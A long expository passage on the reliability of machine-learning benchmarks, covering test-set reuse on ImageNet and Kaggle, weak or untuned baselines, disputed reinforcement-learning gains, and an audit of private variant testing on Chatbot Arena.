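Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original ImageNet test images corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new images. The models' rankings hardly changed. The top model on the original images dropped to third on the new ones and the fourth rose to first, but their original scores had differed by only 0.4 points.

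Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder, despite their efforts to match the old ones. To support this, they built two other ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates. They measured how clear a picture was by the share of paid workers who agreed that it showed the labelled object. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original in the set with 73% agreement, 3.2 points below with 85%, and 2.1 points above with 93%. All the pictures had correct labels, so a detail of how researchers clean the data can move scores by 14 points. Differences in agreement do not fully explain the original drop, though, because the old test set had only 71% agreement and should have been the hardest of the four.

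They offer two possible reasons why years of reusing the test set did so little damage. Researchers may have considered only clear improvements, which is the rule Blum and Hardt proposed for leaderboards in *The Ladder* (2015). Or the models may have been too similar for anyone to find one that did well only on the test set, which corresponds to a high correlation in the formula for the winner's curse. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations, or rule out overfitting that had raised every model's old score by the same amount.

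The lines' slopes are weaker evidence than they look, and weaker than the stable ranking. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each classifier has a skill and each image a difficulty, and accuracy follows the normal curve. If all images become harder by half a standard deviation, a classifier at 90% falls to 78% and one at 95% falls to 87%, so a 5-point lead becomes a 9-point lead. Harder images alone can therefore produce a slope above 1, and the later models could be modestly overfitted without bringing the slope below 1.

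Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, provides a cleaner test because the old and new data are of the same kind. It splits each contest's test data at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores during the contest, while the private scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each.

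They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In 33 of these, public and private scores agreed well across all submissions, and in the exception the organisers confirmed that the split had not been properly random. Among the top tenth of submissions, two more contests stood out, one with only 90 public test items and the other with about 4,000 recordings from just seven people. Elsewhere the effect was typically under 1 point but probably not zero, because gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. With test sets this large, however, even a trivial gap is statistically significant.

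*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper in favour of contests, says its writers were "deeply surprised" by this. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic. It says contestants can easily overfit the public leaderboard, and it plots the contests with the largest differences between public and private scores. Because these were the worst cases, the plots show that overfitting can happen but are not evidence that it usually does.

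One reason for caution in applying the Kaggle result to AI evaluation is the size of the test sets. The most popular of the accuracy contests had 249,344 public test items, which gives a standard error of 0.09 points at 70% accuracy. If all 35,247 submissions were equally good and independent, the best score would be only about 0.4 points too high. On 30 AIME problems, the standard error at the same accuracy is 8.4 points. Kaggle contestants also have little control over the evaluation, because Kaggle scores every submission by the same rule and publishes the final results whether or not contestants like them. The contests therefore test whether people overfit by tuning repeatedly to a large test set, but not what happens when developers choose their own prompts, harnesses and baselines, or decide which scores to release.

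### Does the reassuring result hold for language models?

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks such as ImageNet worked because their rankings carried over to other data even though their scores did not. Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote both *The Ladder* and the Kaggle study, considers rankings the main scientific product of a benchmark. His strongest example is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers made as unlike ImageNet as they could while keeping it the same size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

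But he denies that this stability extends to benchmarks that combine many tasks to rank language models. One reason is the voting problem described earlier, in which adding weak models can change the order of the leaders. The other is that ImageNet models were all trained on the same images, whereas each language model is trained on a different and mostly undisclosed collection of text, so a worse model may win because its training text included more questions like those in the benchmark. In October 2026, after his book on benchmarks had appeared, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarised his view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

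He proposes correcting for unequal preparation by training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports his diagnosis. Language models ranked differently on two related mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, when researchers tested them directly. The two rankings agreed much better after each model received equivalent practice through a method that needs no separate training data. Unequal preparation could therefore distort a ranking even if every developer reported every result.

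Direct checks with new questions are less conclusive. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes one for a leaderboard that ranked text-search systems on 5,793 public queries. On 45 private queries, the leading system came third or fourth on average, depending on the metric. The drop might reflect mild overfitting, but 45 queries are too few to rank close competitors reliably. Developers can also overfit to private questions, because they learn something about the questions from each published score. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that ARC Prize, which runs a contest on abstract puzzles, acknowledged a risk of overfitting after about 10,000 reported scores on the same 100 private tasks.

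The AIME results of Hochlehnert and colleagues allow a rough version of the comparison Recht and colleagues made on ImageNet. R1-Distill-1.5B and the nine models built on it rank in a similar order on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (a rank correlation of about 0.86), and the same two models lead on both. On ImageNet, too, the ranking mostly held, although scores fell.

The five models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B score between 15.7% and 30.7% on AIME 2024, with LIMR first and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version last. On AIME 2025 they score between 7.8% and 10.7%, with LIMR last and the instruction-tuned version tied for first. The AIME 2025 scores are too close for their order to mean much, but the loss of LIMR's 10-point AIME 2024 lead over Qwen2.5-Math-7B needs an explanation.

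Recht and colleagues' difficulty model gives a rough estimate of how much of that loss harder problems could cause. The starting model fell from 20.7% to 8.7%. If the problems had become harder by the same amount for LIMR, its score should have fallen from 30.7% to about 15%, but it fell to 7.8%. Oat-Zero should have scored about 13% but scored 8.8%. Greater difficulty would therefore explain only part of the lost lead, and the rest is consistent with either tuning to AIME 2024 or exposure to its problems in training. However, the test has only 30 problems, and the shortfalls amount to about two problems for LIMR and one for Oat-Zero.

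## Re-runs with properly tuned baselines

Researchers may tune their own method carefully and leave the rival on its default settings. Fresh test data usually won't expose this, because the tuned model really is better than the untuned one and will keep its lead on new questions. Crediting the method with a lead that came from the tuning is a mistake, which researchers can find by tuning the rival too.

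Every number in a comparison with a baseline can be accurate even if the new method had more tuning, a better prompt or more computation, or if the baseline's score came from a paper that used a different configuration.

Suppose two training methods are equally good. Each produces models that score 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point across hyperparameters (the settings researchers choose before training). A team tries 50 settings for its new method and reports the best score, which should be about 72.25% by the winner's curse formula. It tries only one setting for the old method and gets about 70%, so it reports a gain of about 2.25 points. The expected gain would have been 0.7 points if the team had tried 10 settings for the old method, and zero if it had tried 50.

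### Reporting the tuning budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers publish the score they would expect after any given amount of tuning, not just the best score they found. This takes no extra experiments if they chose their settings at random. Let *F*(*v*) be the share of trials that scored *v* or less, and *F*(*v*⁻) the share that scored less than *v*. The expected best score from *n* trials is then

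Σ *v* · [*F*(*v*)ⁿ − *F*(*v*⁻)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all the scores observed. If three trials scored 36, 38 and 40, the expected score is 38 for one trial and 38.9 for the best of two.

The second figure is slightly too low, because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. The three pairs of different trials have best scores of 38, 40 and 40, which average 39.3. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the original estimator is biased, found that it tends to underestimate, and derived an unbiased one.

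Plotting the expected score against the number of tuning trials can show that which model does better depends on how many trials are run. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a neural network on a task that sorts film reviews into five grades. The best accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network, so reporting only the best results would have favored the network. With fewer than about ten trials, however, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy.

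Dodge and colleagues also examined a published comparison of four models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Matching the published scores took two random trials for the simplest baseline and 20 for the model that the paper proposed. This does not prove that the original researchers tuned their own model ten times as much, because they did not report how they tuned any of the models, and some models need more trials than others to reach a respectable score. But with a large tuning budget, all four models did substantially better than published, and the best model changed with the budget.

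Readers could seldom check this themselves. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% reported how many trials the search had taken. A comparison with equal numbers of trials could still be unfair, as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers already know roughly which settings suit a popular method, and trial counts don't include that experience.

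By then, others had begun to re-tune published baselines. In 2017 Melis and colleagues re-tested language models based on the LSTM, a standard design at the time. According to *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026), two supposedly better designs had owed their advantage to more careful tuning, and the ordinary LSTM came first under a fair procedure. In 2018 Lucic and colleagues compared image generators called GANs and found no clear winner. In 2020 Musgrave and colleagues re-examined metric learning, which trains models to judge how similar two items are. Heavy tuning of a baseline can also mislead. Melis and colleagues gave the LSTM 1,500 rounds of tuning on one dataset, so a new model that gets only 20 rounds and loses to it may still be the better design.

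Researchers tend to re-test claims they already doubt, so a list of such cases says little about how common weak baselines are.

### A systematic count in fluid dynamics

Engineers use numerical solvers to approximate solutions to the equations that govern moving fluids, and many articles claim that neural networks can do this faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) tried to find every article available by April 2023 that compared the speed of the two approaches. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the numerical solvers, four that it did worse, and two that the results were similar or mixed.

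They checked the main claim of each of the 76 articles against two rules. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver runs faster on a coarser grid but gives a less accurate answer. Many articles compared a network's speed with that of the very precise solver whose output it was trained on, although the network was less accurate. The same solver run on a coarser grid could also appear many times faster under such a comparison. The second rule is to compare with an efficient solver for the equation in question, since some solvers are orders of magnitude slower than others.

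Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 passed. Twenty-five broke the second rule, and the other 35 broke only the first. The articles that passed tended to claim smaller improvements. McGreivy and Hakim gave articles the benefit of the doubt, which makes the count conservative. But they applied rules they had written themselves, and deciding which solvers are efficient takes expert judgment.

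McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven the standard solver beat the neural network. One network that had seemed 12 times faster than the original baseline was 35 to 500 times slower than the stronger one. In the most cited article in the review, a claimed speed-up of up to 1,000 times fell to 7 times. The ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited articles on fairly simple problems, so the failure rate may not hold for the whole field.

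The review also found signs of selective reporting. Some articles gave running times for only some equations. Three compared their method with a weak baseline in the abstract and a stronger one later in the text. In a separate random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative results.

McGreivy and Hakim tested for reporting bias more directly by examining articles that used physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know to be slower than standard solvers on these problems. Only seven of the 60 articles reported the networks' speed relative to a standard solver, and only five did so in the abstract. Of the 76 articles that claimed a faster method, 61 put the comparison in the abstract. This contrast is somewhat unfair, because an article had to report a speed comparison to be among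 the 76. Researchers may also see no need to repeat a well-known weakness. McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings on reporting bias as evidence rather than proof.

The 79% figure does not transfer directly to language models. McGreivy and Hakim say part of the cause is that many machine-learning researchers know little about numerical solvers. Language-model researchers should know their own baselines better, although they do not always tune them.

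### Optimizers and fine-tuning methods

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives. Several of the earlier papers had run AdamW with settings taken from the published recipe for GPT-3. Tuning just one of these settings, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as most of those claimed for its rivals.

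After Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup fell to about 1.1 times. The best new optimizers were still faster than AdamW, but by much less than their developers had claimed.

Giving every optimizer the same settings would have been unfair because the best settings differed. The best weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that a new optimizer can be put at a disadvantage by using AdamW's settings, as can AdamW by using default settings.

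Even careful studies can disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked the optimizer Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly faster. They attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. The other study did its most thorough tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000, which suited their larger set of chips. Each ranking may be correct for the hardware used in that study.

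Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model by training small added matrices instead of all its weights. They examined 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA. Forty-six reported results at a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, the batch size and the size of the added matrices together. When Lee and colleagues tuned ordinary LoRA and nine of the improved versions, the best results of all ten methods were within 1–2% of each other, although one of the original papers had claimed a gain of 37.2% on commonsense questions.

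*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows that comparing methods at a single learning rate can create a large gap between them. At a very low rate, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on the mathematics test GSM8K, while ordinary LoRA scored 52.8%. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times larger, so it still learns when the rate is too low for ordinary LoRA. Such gains often disappeared when the comparison covered a full range of learning rates.

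Researchers sometimes leave out a much simpler baseline. Code-evolution systems have a language model write programs and improve them over many rounds, and they typically have dozens of hyperparameters. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares these systems with two simple methods, one of which asks the model for many independent programs and has no hyperparameters of its own. Researchers who compared an evolution system with a single attempt by the same model would credit the system's design with any gains from the extra attempts.

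### The dispute over reinforcement-learning gains

In 2025, several widely shared papers reported that language models became much better at mathematics after reinforcement learning with surprisingly poor feedback, such as one example problem or random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven of these papers and argued that most had understated how well the models did before training. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly evaluated.

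Chandak and colleagues compared the papers' starting scores with those published by Qwen, which developed many of the models, and with the standardised evaluations by Hochlehnert and colleagues. They did not re-run any models. They suspected ordinary faults in the evaluations, such as unsuitable temperatures, parsers that missed correct answers, and prompts without worked examples.

A secondhand summary, Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists the alleged fault in each paper. Two papers, one on training with a single example and the other on entropy minimization, tested the starting model at too low a temperature, such as 0.1. The single-example paper reported a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. A third, on the VeriFree method, used a temperature of 0, against Qwen's advice. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* and *Learning to Reason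 without External Rewards* used answer formats that suited the starting model poorly. The last two, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and *Spurious Rewards*, are said to have reported starting scores far below those others had measured.

*Spurious Rewards* made the most surprising claim, that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. The paper reported a starting score of 49.4% for the model, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. Graphcore's summary of the paper estimates how much of each gain would remain after subtracting this difference of about 15 points. Almost none of the 16.4 points from rewarding the answer format alone would remain, compared with about 5 of the 21.4 from random rewards, about 10 of the 24.6 from rewarding wrong answers, and about 15 of the 28.8 from rewarding correct ones.

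A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that this subtraction may be invalid because Chandak and colleagues had a better score only for the model before training. If a better evaluation added 15 points to both scores, the gain would be unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that testing both models in the same setup would be best, but replied that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. The reader concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were probably false.

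An equal increase for both models is unlikely in this case, because it would put the model trained on random rewards at about 86%, above the 82.9% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. So the true gain from random rewards is probably smaller than 21 points, but it could well be larger than 5 points.

In a June 2025 follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team maintains that the results hold across several prompts. The team also reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. The placeholder text also produced a higher score than the prompt Hochlehnert and colleagues had used. The version of *Spurious Rewards* accepted at ICML 2026 still reports the 21.4-point gain.

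The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. *Spurious Rewards* argues that training amplified habits the model already had, particularly writing out code as it reasons, which rose from 65% of answers to over 90%. Chandak and colleagues mainly argue that the training may not have improved the model's reasoning if a better prompt or temperature can raise the score as much. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* similarly attributes many reported gains from fine-tuning to familiarity with the test format. The size of the gain remains in dispute because it depends on the prompt used for the starting score, and several prompts are defensible.

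### A weak baseline caused by a software bug

The standard way to build a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but several recent papers had reported better results from mixing the two. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) retrained the models and traced much of the reported advantage to two bugs in the software used for the supervised baselines.

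The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, it splits each batch of examples into smaller pieces and is supposed to add up what the model learns from all of them, but in one common setup only the first piece reached the optimizer. The second bug gave some words too much weight when results were averaged across pieces of different lengths. Fixing both raised the average score of a Qwen model after supervised fine-tuning from 48.3 to 54.0. An independent implementation in other software scored 53.8. The mixed methods ran on software without the DeepSpeed bug, so that bug lowered only the baseline's score.

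Limozin and colleagues examined five mixed methods, and the bugs did not explain every weak baseline. SRFT used a learning rate for its supervised baseline ten times lower than others used. Better settings cut SRFT's lead over that baseline from 7.6 points to 2.1. Prefix-RFT took its baseline from an earlier paper, LUFFY, along with its fault. For two others, ReLIFT and HPT, Limozin and colleagues could not fully verify the original setup and assumed that the same software problems applied.

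The corrected standard procedure averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the best of the five mixed methods. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the 53.2 comes from SRFT's own paper. Limozin and colleagues re-ran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and both scored lower than published, so using published scores probably helped the mixed methods. Extra computation does not explain the result, since a shortened version of the standard procedure averaged 55.6 with just over half of LUFFY's training computation. SRFT remained ahead on three tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9.

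The mixed methods may still be useful. Their developers had presented them as replacements for the two-stage procedure, so none of them had tried adding one after a properly trained supervised stage. DeepSpeed has since adopted the fix, but the bug had been in the library since September 2024, so other studies that trained a baseline with the library may have the same fault.

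## An audit of a public leaderboard: private testing on Chatbot Arena

Rerunning a published evaluation cannot reveal scores that a developer withheld. The operators of Chatbot Arena have some of those scores because they let developers enter unreleased model variants under code names. The public votes on these variants, and the developer sees the scores privately. The developer could then release one variant and leave the rest off the leaderboard.

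*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that this practice had biased the ranking in favour of a few large companies. The audit covered 243 models from 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025 and used records of about 2 million votes. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and a ninth worked at the Allen Institute for AI. Both organisations have models on the leaderboard. The paper discloses Cohere's entries and explains that the project began when the researchers noticed that users rarely saw one of Cohere's models.

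The leaderboard's operators, then called LMArena, had their own reputation to protect. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised some changes but disputed most of the paper's main claims. Much of the disagreement is about how many points private testing can add to a score, which depends on how the leaderboard calculates scores from votes.

### How votes become scores

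A user of Chatbot Arena types any request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents, so the leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which model *i* beats model *j* with probability σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), the logistic function of the difference between their strengths. Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If there are no ties, these are the values that maximise the sum, over all votes, of log σ(θ of the winner − θ of the loser). The Arena score is the strength on a more readable scale:

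Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) · θ ≈ 1000 + 173.7 · θ

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win 76% of its votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two. The leaderboard can therefore rank hundreds of models without matching every pair.

Every score also contains some luck. If a model meets equally strong opponents in *n* votes, its share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. Near an even match, a small change in θ changes the probability of winning by a quarter as much, so the standard error of θ is four times as large, or 2/√*n*. On the Arena scale that is 347.4/√*n*, or 11.0 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. This calculation treats the opponents' strengths as known.

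### Who tested in private

LMArena removed private variants from the data it released, so Singh and colleagues had to look for them on the live site. Between January and March 2025, they ran a script that collected 5,864 battles (votes between two models), at about 150 a day. The script asked the models "Who are you?", recorded their answers and voted for a tie. The site discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the scores.

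"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images. No academic laboratory had any. Meta ran its tests shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. The paper dates all 27 variants to March, but two of them appear in its data for February battles, so Meta may not have tested them all at once.

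Asking a model who made it yields imperfect evidence. Seven of the variants attributed to Meta, code-named unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, gave only 18 answers in total, and two gave just one each. Other companies also build models on Llama, and some of those models might name Meta. LMArena's own test systems, which pass each request to another model, identified themselves as ChatGPT or a Google model, and Singh and colleagues had to reassign them. The count could also be too low, because fourteen private models never named a developer and a script that covered 150 battles a day would have missed some variants. The audit found six private Cohere models, including two that read images, whereas LMArena counted nine over a slightly longer period. In its reply, LMArena does not dispute the figure of 27 for Meta.

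The audit shows that Meta had many variants to choose from. It could not recover their private scores, so it does not show how far apart the scores were or whether Meta chose the highest-scoring variant. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, as accepted at the NeurIPS conference, no longer names Meta and instead describes a provider that tested 27 private variants before making one public in second place. Meta also entered a different version of Llama 4 from the one it released for download.

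Circumstantial evidence also suggests that the practice was older than the audit. An experimental Gemini model from Google took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model regained the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues argue that a company is unlikely to top the leaderboard twice in a week unless it is testing several variants at once. That is plausible, but companies can also release updates in quick succession without choosing them by their Arena scores.

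### An open policy or a hidden one?

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few developers. LMArena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that large laboratories submitted more because they developed more. It added that Cohere had tested two to three times as many unreleased models as laboratories such as xAI and OpenAI.

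Both accounts are partly right. The rules were already public, but LMArena thought this part needed spelling out and promised that a future version of its policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants. A small laboratory could have read that it was allowed to test an unreleased model without realising that it could test ten and list one. Singh and colleagues infer from the absence of academic variants that only some developers knew. But academic laboratories also have fewer variants to test, so the absence of their variants is weak evidence of secrecy.

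Telling every developer about the private testing option would make the contest fairer but would not make the scores more accurate. If every developer tested 27 variants and listed only the best, all the new scores would be too high at first, and a reader comparing them with older entries would overestimate progress.

### How much the best of many variants gains

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose variants have true scores scattered around 1200. They generated votes for each variant, estimated the scores, and recorded the highest estimate as they increased the number of variants to 50. The second version of their paper reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and an appendix, but about 100 points from only 10 in a summary of findings. Fewer variants should gain less, so these figures cannot both come from the same simulation. The larger one may be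 left over from the first version, since LMArena objected in its reply to a claim of more than 100 points. The NeurIPS abstract gives neither figure.

LMArena objected that the simulation plotted in the original paper was unrelated to Chatbot Arena. The best variant gains more when the simulated variants differ more, and Singh and colleagues had chosen how much they differed. By LMArena's analysis, the gain is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

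The winner's curse formula puts these claims on a common scale. Dividing each gain by *e*(*N*), the expected maximum of *N* standard normal values, gives the spread between variants that would produce that gain.

| Source of the claim | Variants | Gain in points | Implied standard deviation of the variants' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | 50 | 27 |
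| LMArena | 50 | 11 | 5 |

The two sides nearly agree about the effect of luck. LMArena's estimated standard deviation of 5 points is slightly less than the 6.3 points that luck alone should produce after 3,000 votes, so luck would account for all of it, without any real differences between variants. By the formula, the best of 50 identical variants would gain 14 points. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 points for the same case because they approximate *e*(*N*) as √(2 ln *N*), which is about a quarter too high for 50 variants.

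Their larger disagreement is about variants that truly differ. If the variants' measured scores have a standard deviation of 27 points, and luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 6.3, then their true scores have a standard deviation of about 26, because variances add. About 47 of the 50 points that Singh and colleagues report would then come from choosing a variant that voters truly prefer, and only 3 from luck. The same calculation for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each gives the following averages.

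| Standard deviation of true scores | Total gain | Part due to luck | Part due to voters' real preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| 20 | 42 | 4 | 38 |

These figures are based on the assumption that luck affects each variant's score independently. Yang and Chen calculated that 27 variants can be equivalent to as few as five independent tries, but they were considering variants that answer the same questions. Independence is a more reasonable assumption on Chatbot Arena, where each variant gets its own users and requests.

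Whether the right-hand column counts as distortion depends on what a reader wants from the leaderboard. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, and that any sizeable gain has to come from a better model. If the developer releases the winning variant, that part of its score is accurate, since voters will go on preferring it. Singh and colleagues answer that a rival with one entry can't choose among variants in this way. In their simulation, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because its developer submits the best of several variants, while the stronger family's developer submits only one. Readers would then be wrong to conclude that the weaker family's developer generally builds better models, even if its listed model deserves its place.

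### Two experiments on the live leaderboard

No outsider knows how much Meta's variants differed, but Singh and colleagues tested how much scores can vary by submitting Cohere's own models in March 2025. They first entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then entered two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on some benchmarks. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

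LMArena pointed out that the paper had left out the confidence intervals for the identical copies, which overlapped. The second version includes them. The intervals extend about 21 points either side of each score. If they are 95% intervals, the 17-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors, and identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. LMArena is right that the copies' scores are statistically consistent with each other, but a developer could still have published the 1069 and withheld the 1052, as Singh and colleagues say. With intervals this wide, submitting the same model twice and keeping the better score would gain about 6 points on average.

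The 38-point gap between the two Aya-Vision-32B variants is about 2.2 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so voters probably did like one variant more than the other. Taken at face value, the gap implies that true scores have a standard deviation of about 24 points, close to the 26 in the simulation. But a single pair of variants is very weak evidence about spread, and the true standard deviation could be near zero or several times larger. Singh and colleagues also chose two variants with different strengths, and another company's variants might be more alike.

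The intervals are about as wide as the formula predicts for 1,000 votes, rather than the 3,000 in LMArena's estimate. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 22 points from luck, compared with 13 at 3,000 votes each.

Small gains can change a model's rank because the scores are so close together. Four models were within 17 points and nine were within 38, or about one place for every four points, so even an 11-point gain, LMArena's figure, would have moved a model up two or three places in that part of the table. At the top, Huang and colleagues had shown that removing two votes could be enough to change the leader.

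### What fresh votes can remove

LMArena's main defence is that users keep voting on a model after its release. These votes are fresh test data, so on average they don't include the luck that helped the variant win.

An advantage due to luck fades more slowly if the operator keeps the votes cast before release. If a variant won with *n* votes and then collects *m* more, a score based on all of them retains roughly *n*/(*n* + *m*) of that advantage. A 13-point advantage from 3,000 votes would fall to about 8 points after 2,000 new votes, and to about 2 after 16,000. A score based only on votes cast after release would have no such advantage, though it would be noisier at first.

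New votes do not remove an advantage gained by matching voters' tastes. Suppose one of a developer's variants writes longer, friendlier answers that Chatbot Arena's users prefer but that are no more accurate. That variant would win the private test and keep its lead however many similar users voted later. Chatbot Arena's users are also not typical of AI users in general. Singh and colleagues note that software developers are overrepresented among them, and that in a sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

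Some requests on Chatbot Arena repeat earlier ones, so a developer that sees many of one month's requests has some idea of what voters will ask the next month. Cohere received 197,217 single-message conversations from the site between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month cut the total by about 20% on average. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

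### Who gets the data

Private testing gives a developer data as well as scores. Developers that serve their own models to the site receive every request sent to those models, while others could ask for only 20% of the data involving theirs. A developer that enters more variants sees more requests. Cohere's share of requests rose from 5.9% with one private variant to 19.4% with three.

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from how often its models appeared in battles. Google received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Another 41 models that the paper classes as fully open-source, based on their licences, received 8.9%. LMArena objected that the paper had put open models' share at 8.8% by leaving out models such as Llama and Gemma, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The paper's second version counts both groups, and their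 shares add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Proprietary models received the other 61.4%. Per model, they received about 1.4 times as much data as open-weight models and 2.4 times as much as open-source ones.

The gap is larger in the paper's figures for individual models. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each took part in 34% of the battles the script recorded, compared with 3.3% for the busiest model from Reka, a small company. These are maximums from samples of 100 to 200 battles a day, so developers with many models are more likely to get an unusually high figure by luck. But luck cannot explain a tenfold difference. LMArena said that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

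An earlier paper by the leaderboard's own creators had proposed a different rule. It would choose each pair of models with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that pair, or

√(*V*/*n*) − √(*V*/(*n* + 1))

where *V* is the estimated variance for the pair and *n* is the number of votes it already has. With equal variances, a pair with 100 votes would appear about eight times as often as one with 400. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that the site used this rule.

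"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested whether training on Chatbot Arena data improves results by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on three mixtures of examples, with 0%, 30% or 70% taken from the site. It then compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. The abstract reports the gain from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative increase of 112%. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

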